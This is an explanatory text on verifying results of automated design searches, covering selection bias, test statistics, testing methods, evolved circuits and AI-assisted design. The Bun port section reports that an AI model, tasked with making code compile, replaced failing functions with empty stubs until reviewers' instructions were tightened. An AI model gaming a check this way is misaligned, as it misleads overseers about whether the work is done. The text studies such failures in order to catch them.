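The case τ = σ can be worked out without algebra. The winner's lead over the average candidate, y − m, is the sum of a real advantage, t − m, and luck, e. These are independent and have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of the lead, and she should halve the apparent gain.

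For other values, she needs the share k of the lead that is real on average. The covariance of (t − m) − k(y − m) with y is τ² − k(τ² + σ²), which is zero if k = τ²/(τ² + σ²). For normal distributions, zero covariance implies independence, so learning y leaves the average of that expression at zero. Hence

expected t = m + (y − m) τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If τ and σ are both 1%, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4%, and the best of 8,000 candidates scores about 5.4% above the average, but its true lead is about 2.7%. Without noise, the search would have returned a candidate with a true lead of 3.8%, so the noise also led her to a worse design. If the noise is three times the true spread, only a tenth of the apparent lead is real.

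The winner's lead is over the average candidate, which may be worse than the baseline. Suppose the average candidate is 2% below the baseline and the winner measures 3% above the baseline, an apparent lead of 5%. If half of that lead is real, the winner is expected to be 2.5% better than the average candidate, and so only 0.5% better than the baseline.

To estimate σ, she can measure one unchanged candidate several times. The variance of all the scores is τ² + σ², so subtracting σ² gives τ². Smith and Winkler used a fuller version of this method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A similar paper used it a year later, and its co-author discusses both papers in *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

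The formula assumes a normal distribution, which a search may not produce. Most candidates could be small variations on a mediocre design while a few are far better, and halving the gain would then underrate a real breakthrough. The correction is a reasonable guide to how sceptical to be, but a new measurement is better evidence.

### Fresh data, and how it wears out

The operator should re-measure the finalists on data that the search did not use. Suppose she runs each of the top 20 on 16 new samples of jobs. Averaging 16 independent measurements cuts the noise from 1% to 0.25%. Even if all 20 are equally good, the top scorer's average will be only about 0.5% too high, compared with 3.8% before. She should then measure the winner once more on new data and report that figure, because it has no selection bias.

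The winning rule needs to be tested on jobs that the search did not use. Rerunning it on the jobs from the search averages out variations in machine speed, but a rule that happened to suit those jobs will suit them again.

A held-out test gradually loses its value as its results are used to make choices. If someone tries 100 equally good designs on one held-out set and keeps the best, its score is about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The bias can also build up without direct comparisons between designs, if they adjust something after seeing each held-out result.

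In a 2015 paper on what they called the reusable holdout, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used invented data to show that held-out data can give a misleading score if it was also used to build the rule being tested. Each record had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen at random from two equally likely values, so no rule could predict the labels of new records more than half the time. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed related to the label in both the training data and the held-out data, then combined 500 of them into a prediction rule. The rule scored over 60% on the held-out data because checking each attribute against that data had selected attributes that were related to the label there by chance, even though such a check looks like good practice.

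Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program between the analyst and the held-out data. If the training score and the held-out score roughly agree, the program returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst learns very little about the individual held-out cases, so the set remains useful for many more questions.

An operator can get some of this protection by asking only whether each design passes or fails. Ten pass-or-fail results have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, so a fixed procedure that receives them can end with at most 1,024 different designs. With exact scores, it could end with far more. The operator should also log every use of the set and keep one batch for a single final measurement. If new jobs arrive every day, those recorded after the search ended make a good final batch.

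### How much testing a failure rate needs

For many designs, the operator cares less about average performance than about rare failures. A design that fails on a fraction p of inputs will pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. A design with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to pass all 3,000 tests, so if none fails, the operator can put the rate below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

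To show with 95% confidence that a design's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p random tests with no failures, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. At ten tests a second, a limit of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests, or three and a half days. A limit of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion tests, or nine and a half years.

One failure raises the number of tests needed for the 1-in-1,000 limit from about 3,000 to about 4,750. Repairing the fault instead creates a new design, which needs 3,000 tests of its own.

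A clean test record can be misleading if the search used it to select the candidate. If 8,000 candidates each fail on 1 input in 1,000, about 400 of them will pass 3,000 tests by luck. A search that returns only candidates that passed every test may return one of those 400. The tester therefore has to test the returned candidate on 3,000 new inputs after the search has finished.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If 3,000 tests are slight variations of 30 examples, they may be worth little more than 30 tests, and 30 tests without a failure only put the failure rate below about 1 in 10. It assumes, too, that the tests come from the conditions in which people will use the design. Passing three million requests recorded on quiet weekdays doesn't show that failures will be rare during a holiday rush.

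### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this counting requires the operator to recognise a failure. If a search returns a faster route planner, for example, she may not know the shortest route between two addresses and so be unable to tell whether the planner has found it.

She can run an older planner on the same journeys and investigate every difference. Engineers call this differential testing. If the old planner finds a valid route of 12.4 km and the new one returns 12.9 km, the new one has missed a shorter route. If the new one returns 12.1 km, it may have found a better route or ignored a one-way street, so she has to inspect the route. This is like comparing two circuits with a solver, except that it covers only the journeys she tries. It also misses any mistake that both planners make.

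Differential testing can extend a large test suite to cases where nobody has written down the right answer. In October 2026, Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript code, gained a type checker that its developers had ported from an existing one. It passes all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests, but Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, writes that such tests "aren't enough" for so complex a program. The developers also deliberately misconfigured 72 popular open-source projects, for instance by leaving out required packages, and compared the errors the two type checkers reported. Each error had to match in file, line, column and error code.

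Without an older program to compare against, the operator can test relations between outputs. On a map of two-way streets, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A. If the route planner returns 12.4 km one way and 12.9 km the other, at least one answer is wrong. Doubling the length of every street must double the shortest distance, and closing a street must never reduce it. Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues named this approach metamorphic testing in 1998. The operator still needs some known answers, because a planner that returns 0 km for every journey passes all these tests.

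Property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularized in 2000 with their tool QuickCheck, generates inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. Suppose the property is that a sorting program's output contains the same items as its input, and a search returns a program that drops repeated items. If the tool generates lists of ten random 32-bit numbers, only about one list in 95 million contains a repeat, so the fault will probably go unnoticed. If it picks the ten numbers from 0 to 9, 99.96% of the lists contain a repeat and the fault appears almost at once. The tool then shrinks the failing list, removing items and lowering numbers as long as the program still fails, until it reaches a list such as [0, 0] that makes the fault obvious.

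The operator can also run a second search for cases where the design performs badly. To test a rule for using cheap spot machines, this search could start from a record of when the machines were available, change it slightly, and keep the changes that make the rule perform worse than the greedy baseline. It might find that the rule does worse under a pattern of availability that she knows occurs every Monday.

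Engineers do something similar with programs that read files or text. A coverage-guided fuzzer makes random changes to an input and keeps the new version if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs did not reach. Suppose a program crashes if its input starts with four particular bytes. A random input has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of starting that way. But if the program compares the bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can keep each partial match. It then needs about 256 tries per byte, or roughly 1,000 in total if it always changes the right byte.

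Bun's developers run a fuzzer of this kind on all its parsers, and by July 2026, 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. The operator cannot infer a failure rate from such figures, because a fuzzer favours inputs that users rarely supply.

### The port of Bun to Rust

In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI to translate the whole program from Zig to Rust. Zig programmers manage memory by hand, and Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and most of the evidence about the port comes from him.

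Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once in a loop. One copy wrote or repaired some code, two others saw only the change and looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. When the goal was to make the code compile, the model at first exploited this goal by replacing some of the functions that would not compile with empty stubs. This stopped after Sumner tightened the reviewers' instructions. He read a lot of the code himself, but the port added about a million lines, so he depended heavily on Bun's existing tests.

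Bun's developers had written those tests in TypeScript, so they could run the same tests on both versions. On Debian Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Some tests looked for memory leaks, some used up every network connection the machine allowed, and some started about 10,000 processes. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after the suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

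By 8 July, the developers knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four:

- The Zig code had a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust omits such checks from release builds, so reloading a web page after an edit sometimes failed there, although it worked in debug builds.
- A function that reads text crashed on one encoding if the data had an odd number of bytes.
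- A placeholder value cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more.
- A formatting error made the package name "oxfmt" appear as "oxfmtr".

A test could have caught each of these, but only with the right kind of build, an odd-length input, a very large project or that particular output.

Dividing 3 by 60,624 does not show that Bun's failure rate is below 1 in 20,000, because the developers chose the tests themselves instead of drawing them at random from what users do. The loop also used the suite as its scorer, repairing the code until every test passed. Holding back a random tenth of the 4,174 test files until the end would have given much better evidence. The share of those files that failed on their first run would have indicated how often the port went wrong where no test had guided its repairs.

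A port that passes the old tests can keep the old faults. The last Zig version leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to bundle a 60-module project, and its test suite had not prevented the leak. The developers fixed it in the Rust version after improving their leak-detection tools.

Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics objected that some tests had changed so that the Rust version would pass. Both statements can be true, and there can be good reasons to change a test. One test required an error when Bun read data nested 25,000 levels deep, but the Rust version used less memory per level and read the data successfully. Anyone who relies on an old test suite should ask for a list of the changed tests, with a reason for each.

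Using the port exposed more faults. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had run on it since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code. The port's first stable release, Bun 1.4.0, followed on 20 August. Bun's release notes for version 1.4.1 listed 202 fixed issues, including at least 15 faults introduced in 1.4.0. For example, a web request with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out too early.

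The notes do not attribute these faults to the port, and some probably have other causes. The same release also included rewritten modules for web connections and fixes for over 2,900 issues (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). A few dozen known faults is still a small number for a program of this size. The tests were good enough to make the port usable within weeks, but Sumner could not have learned from them which faults remained.

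### Faults on very rare inputs

Some faults are so rare that no practical number of random tests is likely to find them. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, n independent tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of finding it, which is roughly np when np is small. If a fault affects one input in a trillion, 3 million tests have about a 3 in a million chance of finding it.

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. At that rate, its engineers would have needed about 27 billion random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer.

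Random testing is equally unlikely to find a rare fault whether it is accidental or planted. If an accidental fault affects one input in a trillion, users will seldom encounter it, as long as their inputs resemble the tested ones. But someone who planted the fault knows which input triggers it and can supply that input every day, so a low failure rate on random tests gives no protection against that person. A planted fault might have come from the starting program, a library or the model that wrote the candidates, so the operator can't rule it out just because she trusts her own team.

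A fuzzer helps only if inputs close to the trigger change the program's behavior, which lets the fuzzer identify and keep partial matches. Otherwise, the operator needs evidence from the design itself. A proof that covers every input would rule out the fault, and a careful reader might find it if the program is short. If neither option is available, the operator can reduce the risk by accepting inputs only from people she trusts, or by having a simpler program check each output before anything acts on it.

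## Checking designs that must be built

Building every candidate amplifier or antenna is rarely practical, so a search usually scores them in a simulator, a program that uses physical equations to calculate how an object should behave. Every simulator is wrong about some objects. Engineers who design conventional parts seldom run into these errors, because the simulator's developers tested it on such parts. A search tries much stranger shapes and keeps whatever scores best, which can include a bad design that the simulator overrates.

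*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes a case from the 1990s. Robert Feldt was evolving programs to control the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier, and he scored them higher for putting less force on the aircraft. Some programs braked so hard that the calculated force was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, which gave them perfect scores. In a follow-up collection, Dharna and colleagues find that newer AI models have not solved the problem.

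Measuring again reduces the selection bias caused by noisy scores, but rerunning a simulator repeats its error, so the operator needs evidence from another source. A search can avoid simulation by wiring up each candidate and measuring it. It can then exploit only effects that really occur, but these include the effects of objects in the room that nobody accounted for.

### An oscillator that was a radio receiver

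An oscillator is a circuit whose output voltage swings up and down at a steady rate without any input. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator that would swing 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). The circuit had to use ten transistors and no capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing. Programmable switches could connect the transistors in any arrangement, which let the search wire up a candidate in under a millisecond and measure its real output.

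Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. Layzell had found that rewarding only oscillation gave the search nothing to improve on, so the scorer also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was noise. The scorer took 20 frequency readings over 2 milliseconds and rewarded those that were steady and close to 25 kHz.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal whose frequency jumped about. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which stayed steady for long enough to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial. When someone held a hand near the board, the output voltage of many of these circuits rose.

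Measuring for a full second would probably have exposed the receivers. The real oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They would start again whether the iron was on or off, but not if the switches were set in a different order. In an earlier experiment, circuits had worked only with the oscilloscope attached, because they used it as a path to ground. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

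An operator can look for such dependencies without understanding the circuit. She disconnects every instrument that is not part of the design, switches off nearby equipment, moves the circuit to a shielded box, starts it up in different ways and replaces each part with another of the same type. Bird and Layzell also simulated their oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real board, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. Such a disagreement between simulation and hardware is a warning that the design depends on something missing from the model.

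### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a mid-1990s search for a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. The search could use a 10 × 10 corner of cells on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells can be reconfigured by software. It had no clock and no outside parts to measure time. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, but the slower tone takes a millisecond to repeat, 200,000 times as long.

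The search kept 50 configurations at a time and tested each for five seconds on the real chip. Thompson first had to correct the measurement, because his instrument for averaging the output voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones. A circuit that merely passed its input to its output therefore scored above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He rescaled the readings so that these circuits scored zero.

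After 5,000 generations, or two to three weeks, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other. Thompson then fixed the values of as many cells as he could without changing the behaviour, which left 32 that mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit perform worse. He suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a diagram of the logic.

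During the search, the chip had stayed within 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out. When he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the 1 kHz tone produced false pulses.

Thompson's evidence is narrower than the story people often tell, in which the circuit failed on every other chip. He moved the final population to another region of the same chip, where the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. The search adapted easily to the new region, since another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect there and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

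Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This should favour circuits that tolerate variation, and it need not slow the search because the chips can run in parallel. Those chips would then be part of the scorer, so the acceptance test would still need chips and temperatures that the search had not used.

### From a surrogate model to a batch of chips

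Suppose an operator wants an amplifier chip. She runs the cheap checks before the expensive ones, so that fewer candidates reach each stage.

The search often uses a surrogate model. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) divides part of a circuit into a grid of 15 × 15 squares, each with or without metal, which gives 2²²⁵ (about 5 × 10⁶⁷) possible layouts. A neural network predicts the electrical behaviour of a layout in under a millisecond, and a genetic algorithm uses these predictions to search. The network was trained on random layouts in which metal covered about half the area on average. Its errors are likely to grow as the search moves towards layouts unlike these, so it may be less accurate on the returned candidate than tests on random layouts suggest.

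Next, the operator runs a detailed electromagnetic simulation of the finalists. It divides each structure into small pieces and solves Maxwell's equations on them. She repeats the simulation with smaller pieces, and if the results differ much, she can't rely on either.

She needs an independent second solver to find mistakes in the simulator's code or material data, which a finer mesh does not expose. The second solver should preferably come from a different developer and use a different numerical method. She should give it the file that will go to the factory instead of the search's own grid, since converting between them can introduce errors. For example, two squares that touch only at a corner may be connected in one program and separate in another. The 15 × 15 design avoids this ambiguity by enlarging each square by 20%, so that diagonal neighbours overlap. She should also look up the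 material constants again, because the two solvers' results will match if both use the same wrong value.

The next step is to have a prototype made, which is slow and expensive for radio chips. *Top-Metal-Only RFIC Retargeting for Fast Specs-to-Silicon Iteration* attributes this to long fabrication cycles and the cost of a full set of masks, the patterns a factory uses to print each layer. It proposes keeping the lower layers and redesigning only the top metal, which makes a second attempt cheaper.

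A prototype that works on the bench has been tested in only one set of conditions, but chips vary in manufacture, supply voltage and temperature. Combining the highest and lowest values of these three gives 2³ = 8 conditions to test, called corners. *Fully Automatically Synthesized mm-Wave Low-Noise Amplifiers for 5G/6G Applications* (2025) takes these variations into account during the design of 28 GHz amplifiers. An engineer can often argue that a familiar circuit performs worst at a corner, but nobody can make that argument for an opaque layout, so the operator should also test conditions chosen at random from inside the range.

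Finally, she measures several units. As with software tests, a short run without failures proves little. If five out of five units work, she can be 95% confident only that at least 55% of all units will work. To be equally confident that at least 95% will work, she needs 59 working units in a row. She should take the units from different batches, because chips cut from the same wafer are much more alike.

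### Why the second check must make different mistakes

Suppose a search generates 10,000 candidates, of which 100 would work. The surrogate passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, so 90 good and 495 bad candidates remain. Only 15% of these 585 are good, even though the surrogate classified 95% of the original 10,000 correctly.

A second check passes 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If its mistakes are independent of the surrogate's, about 86 good and 50 bad candidates remain, so 63% are good. If it makes all the surrogate's mistakes, it accepts all 495 bad candidates that the surrogate accepted, and the share of good candidates stays at about 15%. The table includes a case in between, where half of those bad candidates are certain to pass the second check.

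| Surrogate's mistakes that the second check repeats | Good candidates left | Bad candidates left | Share that are good | Average number of prototypes per working one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 50 | 63% | 1.6 |
| Half | 86 | 272 | 24% | 4.2 |
| All | 86 | 495 | 15% | 6.8 |

The detailed simulator is often the program that produced the surrogate's training data. It can reveal where the surrogate fails to reproduce its results, but not its own errors, which the surrogate learned from that data. If the simulator underestimates how much energy a narrow strip of metal loses, both programs will overrate layouts full of narrow strips. Only a measurement or a solver with better data will expose the problem.

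The 5% figure may also be too low. An engineer would normally measure it on candidates that the search did not choose, but the search selects for high scores and so finds bad candidates that the surrogate overrates. If 30% of the bad candidates passed, 2,970 of them would join the 90 good ones, and 3% of the passing candidates would be good. An independent second check would raise that share only to 22%. The operator can estimate the rate for her own search by running the detailed simulator on a random sample of the candidates that the surrogate passed.

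### Radio chips from Princeton and USC

Radio chips have now gone through much of this sequence. An amplifier chip needs metal structures to carry the signal between its transistors and the outside world. Engineers usually start from known shapes and adjust them through many slow electromagnetic simulations. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), a Princeton group trained a neural network to emulate these simulations for almost any flat metal shape and used it to search for an amplifier's output structure.

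The group aimed for a range of 30 to 100 GHz, and the finished amplifier covered 30 to 94 GHz. Its maximum output was 16.7 to 19.5 dBm (47 to 89 milliwatts), depending on frequency. Its power-added efficiency, the share of the supplied electrical power that it adds to the signal, was between 16% and 24.7%. This is good evidence that the emulator was accurate enough to find a working design, but the chip would have failed an acceptance test for the full 30 to 100 GHz.

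Later work at Princeton automates more of the process. In *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), reinforcement learning chooses the circuit and its component values, and inverse design generates the metal structures around it. The output is a layout file ready for fabrication, and the researchers had chips made and measured them. Electronics For You reports that the generated layouts matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them.

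Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California (USC) search for chip designs without using a neural network, as Gruet (2026) describes in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. Their search starts from a simple shape such as a spiral and adds or removes small squares of metal on up to seven layers. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if performance improves. Chenna says generating enough training data for a neural network would take decades, since a single component can have 10³²⁴ possible layouts.

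The USC search considers only layouts that current factories can make. Factories publish design rules, such as the narrowest strip and the smallest gap they can print reliably. A search without these rules can return a shape that someone has to alter before manufacture, and the altered shape needs checking again. Building in the rules prevents this, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished chip will behave as simulated. Running a full simulation each time avoids the surrogate's errors, but the simulator can still be wrong.

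Tower Semiconductor made the chips with its standard processes. According to *Topology-Optimized Nonintuitive Multilayered mm-Wave Power Amplifiers*, the prototypes reached a peak efficiency above 30% and an output above 17.3 dBm (54 milliwatts) in W-band (75 to 110 GHz). They take up less than 0.08 square millimetres. *Inverse Design of Multilayered Pixelated mm-Wave Power Amplifiers* reports that the algorithms generated complete layouts, including the transistors, in a few days. The group has extended the search to low-noise amplifiers, which boost faint incoming signals. In *MIM Capacitor-Assisted Inverse Design of Nonintuitive Amplifiers*, the search also sets the number, size and position of the capacitors.

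The efficiency figures don't show that USC's method is better than Princeton's. USC reports a peak efficiency within W-band, while the Princeton amplifier had to work over a range whose highest frequency is more than three times its lowest. Designers often have to give up efficiency to get such a wide range. A fair comparison would give both methods the same specification and manufacturing process.

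Both groups' abstracts summarise their prototypes' performance without giving the number of units measured or the spread between them. One good chip may be enough to show that a design method can work, but an operator who plans to sell thousands needs to know the spread, especially as Chenna and Hashemi say they cannot explain why their layouts perform so well. An engineer would know which dimensions of a familiar layout the factory has to get right. For an opaque layout, the operator can find them by simulation, widening or narrowing one strip at a time and recording how much the performance changes. On a 15 × 15 grid, testing the effect of each square takes only 225 simulations.

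### An evolved antenna that flew

Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) contrasted conventional engineers, who use computers for calculation and testing, with evolutionary designers, who "must trust the entire design process". A group at NASA's Ames Research Center evolved an antenna in simulation for the agency's Space Technology 5 mission. NASA did not have to trust the entire process, because it could build the antenna and measure it like any other.

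The evolved antenna is a small piece of wire with several odd bends that a person would be unlikely to draw by hand. In *Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2006), Gregory Hornby, Al Globus, Derek Linden and colleagues report that a pair of conventional antennas had an efficiency of 38% in tests, while a pair of evolved ones had an efficiency of 93%.

Then the mission's planned orbit changed. The evolved antennas had measured well against the old requirement, but they sent too little signal straight up for the new orbit. The group changed the scorer and evolved, built and tested a new antenna in about four weeks. NASA approved it, and three small spacecraft carried it into orbit in March 2006.

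This design was easy to check physically. A bent wire is cheap to make, and a test chamber can measure its signal in every direction, which is almost exactly what the specification describes. An amplifier chip is harder to check because it takes far longer to make and its specification covers many more properties.

### The A-Lab and its new compounds

In materials research, anyone checking a result must first establish what the laboratory made. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Bernardus Rendy, Yuxing Fei and colleagues presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. Its robots mixed and heated powders to try to make 58 compounds that computer calculations had predicted would be stable. Software analysed the products, and the system tried new recipes when a product fell short. The researchers reported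 making 41 of the 58 compounds (71%) in 17 days.

An attempt counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product, according to the software's analysis of X-ray diffraction. In this technique, X-rays scatter from a powder and form a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms are arranged. Nobody had made the targets before, so the software had no measured patterns for them and instead compared the products' patterns with ones calculated from the predicted structures.

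In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman, Yuhan Liu, Joseph Stiles and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the measured patterns fit the calculated ones poorly, and argued that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered structure.

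For example, a calculation may predict that two metals in a crystal, A and B, occupy separate, regularly alternating positions. In the real powder, they may be mixed at random over the same positions, as in a known alloy. Both versions contain the same elements in the same proportions and can have nearly the same main peaks. The ordered version should also have some extra peaks, but these are often weak. If the software considers only the ordered structure, it can accept the disordered powder as a match and repeat the prediction's mistake.

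Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a human expert could analyse the diffraction data better, but he defended the paper as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. The two sides were partly judging different things. A robot that makes a powder with the right ingredients and improves its own recipes is useful, but the paper claimed novel compounds, and the critics' objections to that claim are convincing. For each compound claimed as new, an operator should ask for an expert's best fit with a disordered structure as well as with the ordered one.

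### What counts as a success in protein design

Protein designers usually want a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. Many searches score candidate sequences with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's network for predicting protein structures, instead of testing each one in the laboratory. A sequence scores high if AlphaFold confidently predicts the intended shape for it, but a search can find sequences that score high and fail in the laboratory.

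Justas Dauparas, Ivan Anishchenko, Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues showed this in *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (2022). Most of the proteins that a search had designed by maximising AlphaFold's confidence were insoluble when bacteria produced them, which often means that a protein has not folded properly. The researchers kept the designed shapes and used a different network, ProteinMPNN, to choose new sequences. Of the 96 new versions they tested, 73 were soluble, and 50 also formed the intended single protein or cluster. Many of the shapes had been reasonable, but the search had found sequences that exploited flaws in AlphaFold.

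Success rates for binders have since risen a great deal, though researchers count successes in different ways:

- In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Joseph Watson, David Juergens, Nathaniel Bennett and colleagues report that 19% of their designs for five targets succeeded. A success had to give at least half the binding signal of a known binder at a concentration of 10 micromolar.
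- In *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025), Martin Pacesa, Lennart Nickel, Christian Schellhaas and colleagues report rates of 10% to 100% depending on the target, with an average of 46.3%. A success was a design with detectable binding.
- In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025), the company Chai Discovery tested at most 20 antibody designs for each of 52 targets. About 16% of the designs bound, and half of the targets had at least one binder.

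The concentration matters because even a weak binder attaches to much of its target if there is enough binder. For a simple one-to-one interaction with plenty of binder, the occupied share of the target is c/(c + K), where c is the binder's concentration and K is the concentration at which half the target is occupied. A binder with K = 10 micromolar occupies half the target at 10 micromolar, but only 0.1% at 10 nanomolar, which is a thousand times lower. It could therefore pass a laboratory screen run at the higher concentration but be useless as a drug that has to work at the lower one.

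An average success rate across designs can also be misleading. If each antibody design had an independent 16% chance of binding, 20 designs would include at least one binder with probability 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. Chai Discovery found a binder for only half of its targets, so the successes must have been concentrated on the easier ones. An operator with a new target should therefore look at the results for similar targets and plan for the possibility that all 20 designs fail.

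These definitions require only that a protein bind to its target. A protein can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells, or bind to many other proteins as well. If the operator needs a drug, her acceptance test must also cover biological effect, unwanted binding and safety, and the drug must go through clinical trials.

### Asking the engineer during the search

All the checks described so far happen after the search has returned a design. Topology optimisation, a method for deciding where to put material within a given space, often returns structures that are efficient on paper but awkward to build. For example, eight or more beams may meet at a single point. The engineer then has to change the requirements and start again.

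Winn, in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*, describes an MIT system that uses the engineer's judgment earlier. The system, which Dat Quoc Ha and colleagues present in *AI-guided human-in-the-loop inverse design of high performance engineering structures* (2026), pauses the optimisation and shows the engineer the regions she is most likely to want to change. She can make the parts in a region thicker or thinner, and the optimisation continues from there. A machine-learning model picks the regions. The researchers trained it on artificial feedback about the appearance, performance and ease of manufacture of thousands of designs.

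In demonstrations, this raised the linear buckling load by 39% and added 15 seconds to the design time. The linear buckling load is the calculated load at which a perfectly made structure would suddenly bend sideways. For a strut with pinned ends it is π²EI/L², where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the length and I depends on the cross-section. For a square strut, I grows with the fourth power of the thickness, so making the strut 9% thicker raises its buckling load by about 41%. An engineer who recognises a slender strut can therefore quickly make small changes in the right places that have a large effect.

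The 39% gain is a calculated one. Real struts are slightly bent and their joints are imperfect, so they can buckle at loads well below the linear prediction. Someone still has to test a built structure under load, or at least simulate one with realistic imperfections. A building or bridge also has to satisfy its certification rules.

An engineer who is asked for input during the search may be less likely to notice what is wrong with the design she helped shape, and the search may learn to produce structures that look right to her. Josephine Carstensen, the senior researcher on the project, says that involving people makes them more willing to accept the result. That helps if the design is good, but it also makes their acceptance weaker evidence of the design's quality. An engineer who took no part in the search should therefore judge the final structure.

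## Checking the claim that a result is new or better

A design can pass its tests and work when built without being new or better than existing designs. An operator who only needs a working design can ignore this, but one who wants to publish it, patent it or replace an existing tool with it needs to check. She searches earlier work first, because finding the same result there makes the remaining checks unnecessary. To claim an improvement, she then compares her design with the strongest baseline she can find, giving the baseline as much computing and tuning as her own search had and measuring both in the same way. She also repeats the search to see how much its results vary, and reports the runs that failed.

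### Searching earlier work

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, claimed on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the post. Bloom's site marks a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, so a problem listed as open may already have been solved.

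GPT-5 had still been useful, because old papers often state a problem in different words, and a language model can find papers that a keyword search misses. An operator can use a language model to search for earlier work before she announces a result, as long as she reads the papers it returns.

She also has to compare conditions, because two results with the same headline number can differ. Shmuel Winograd published a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications in 1968, long before AlphaEvolve returned its scheme with 48. Winograd's method uses the identity

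(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₁x₂ + y₁y₂.

The first two terms on the right are half of an entry in the product. The term x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. Each of the 16 entries takes two multiplications, as does each of the four rows and four columns, for a total of 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. But the identity assumes that y₂x₂ equals x₂y₂, which is usually false when x₂ and y₂ are matrices. Unlike Strassen's method, Winograd's therefore can't multiply large matrices block by block. AlphaEvolve's scheme was new because it can do so with 48 multiplications.

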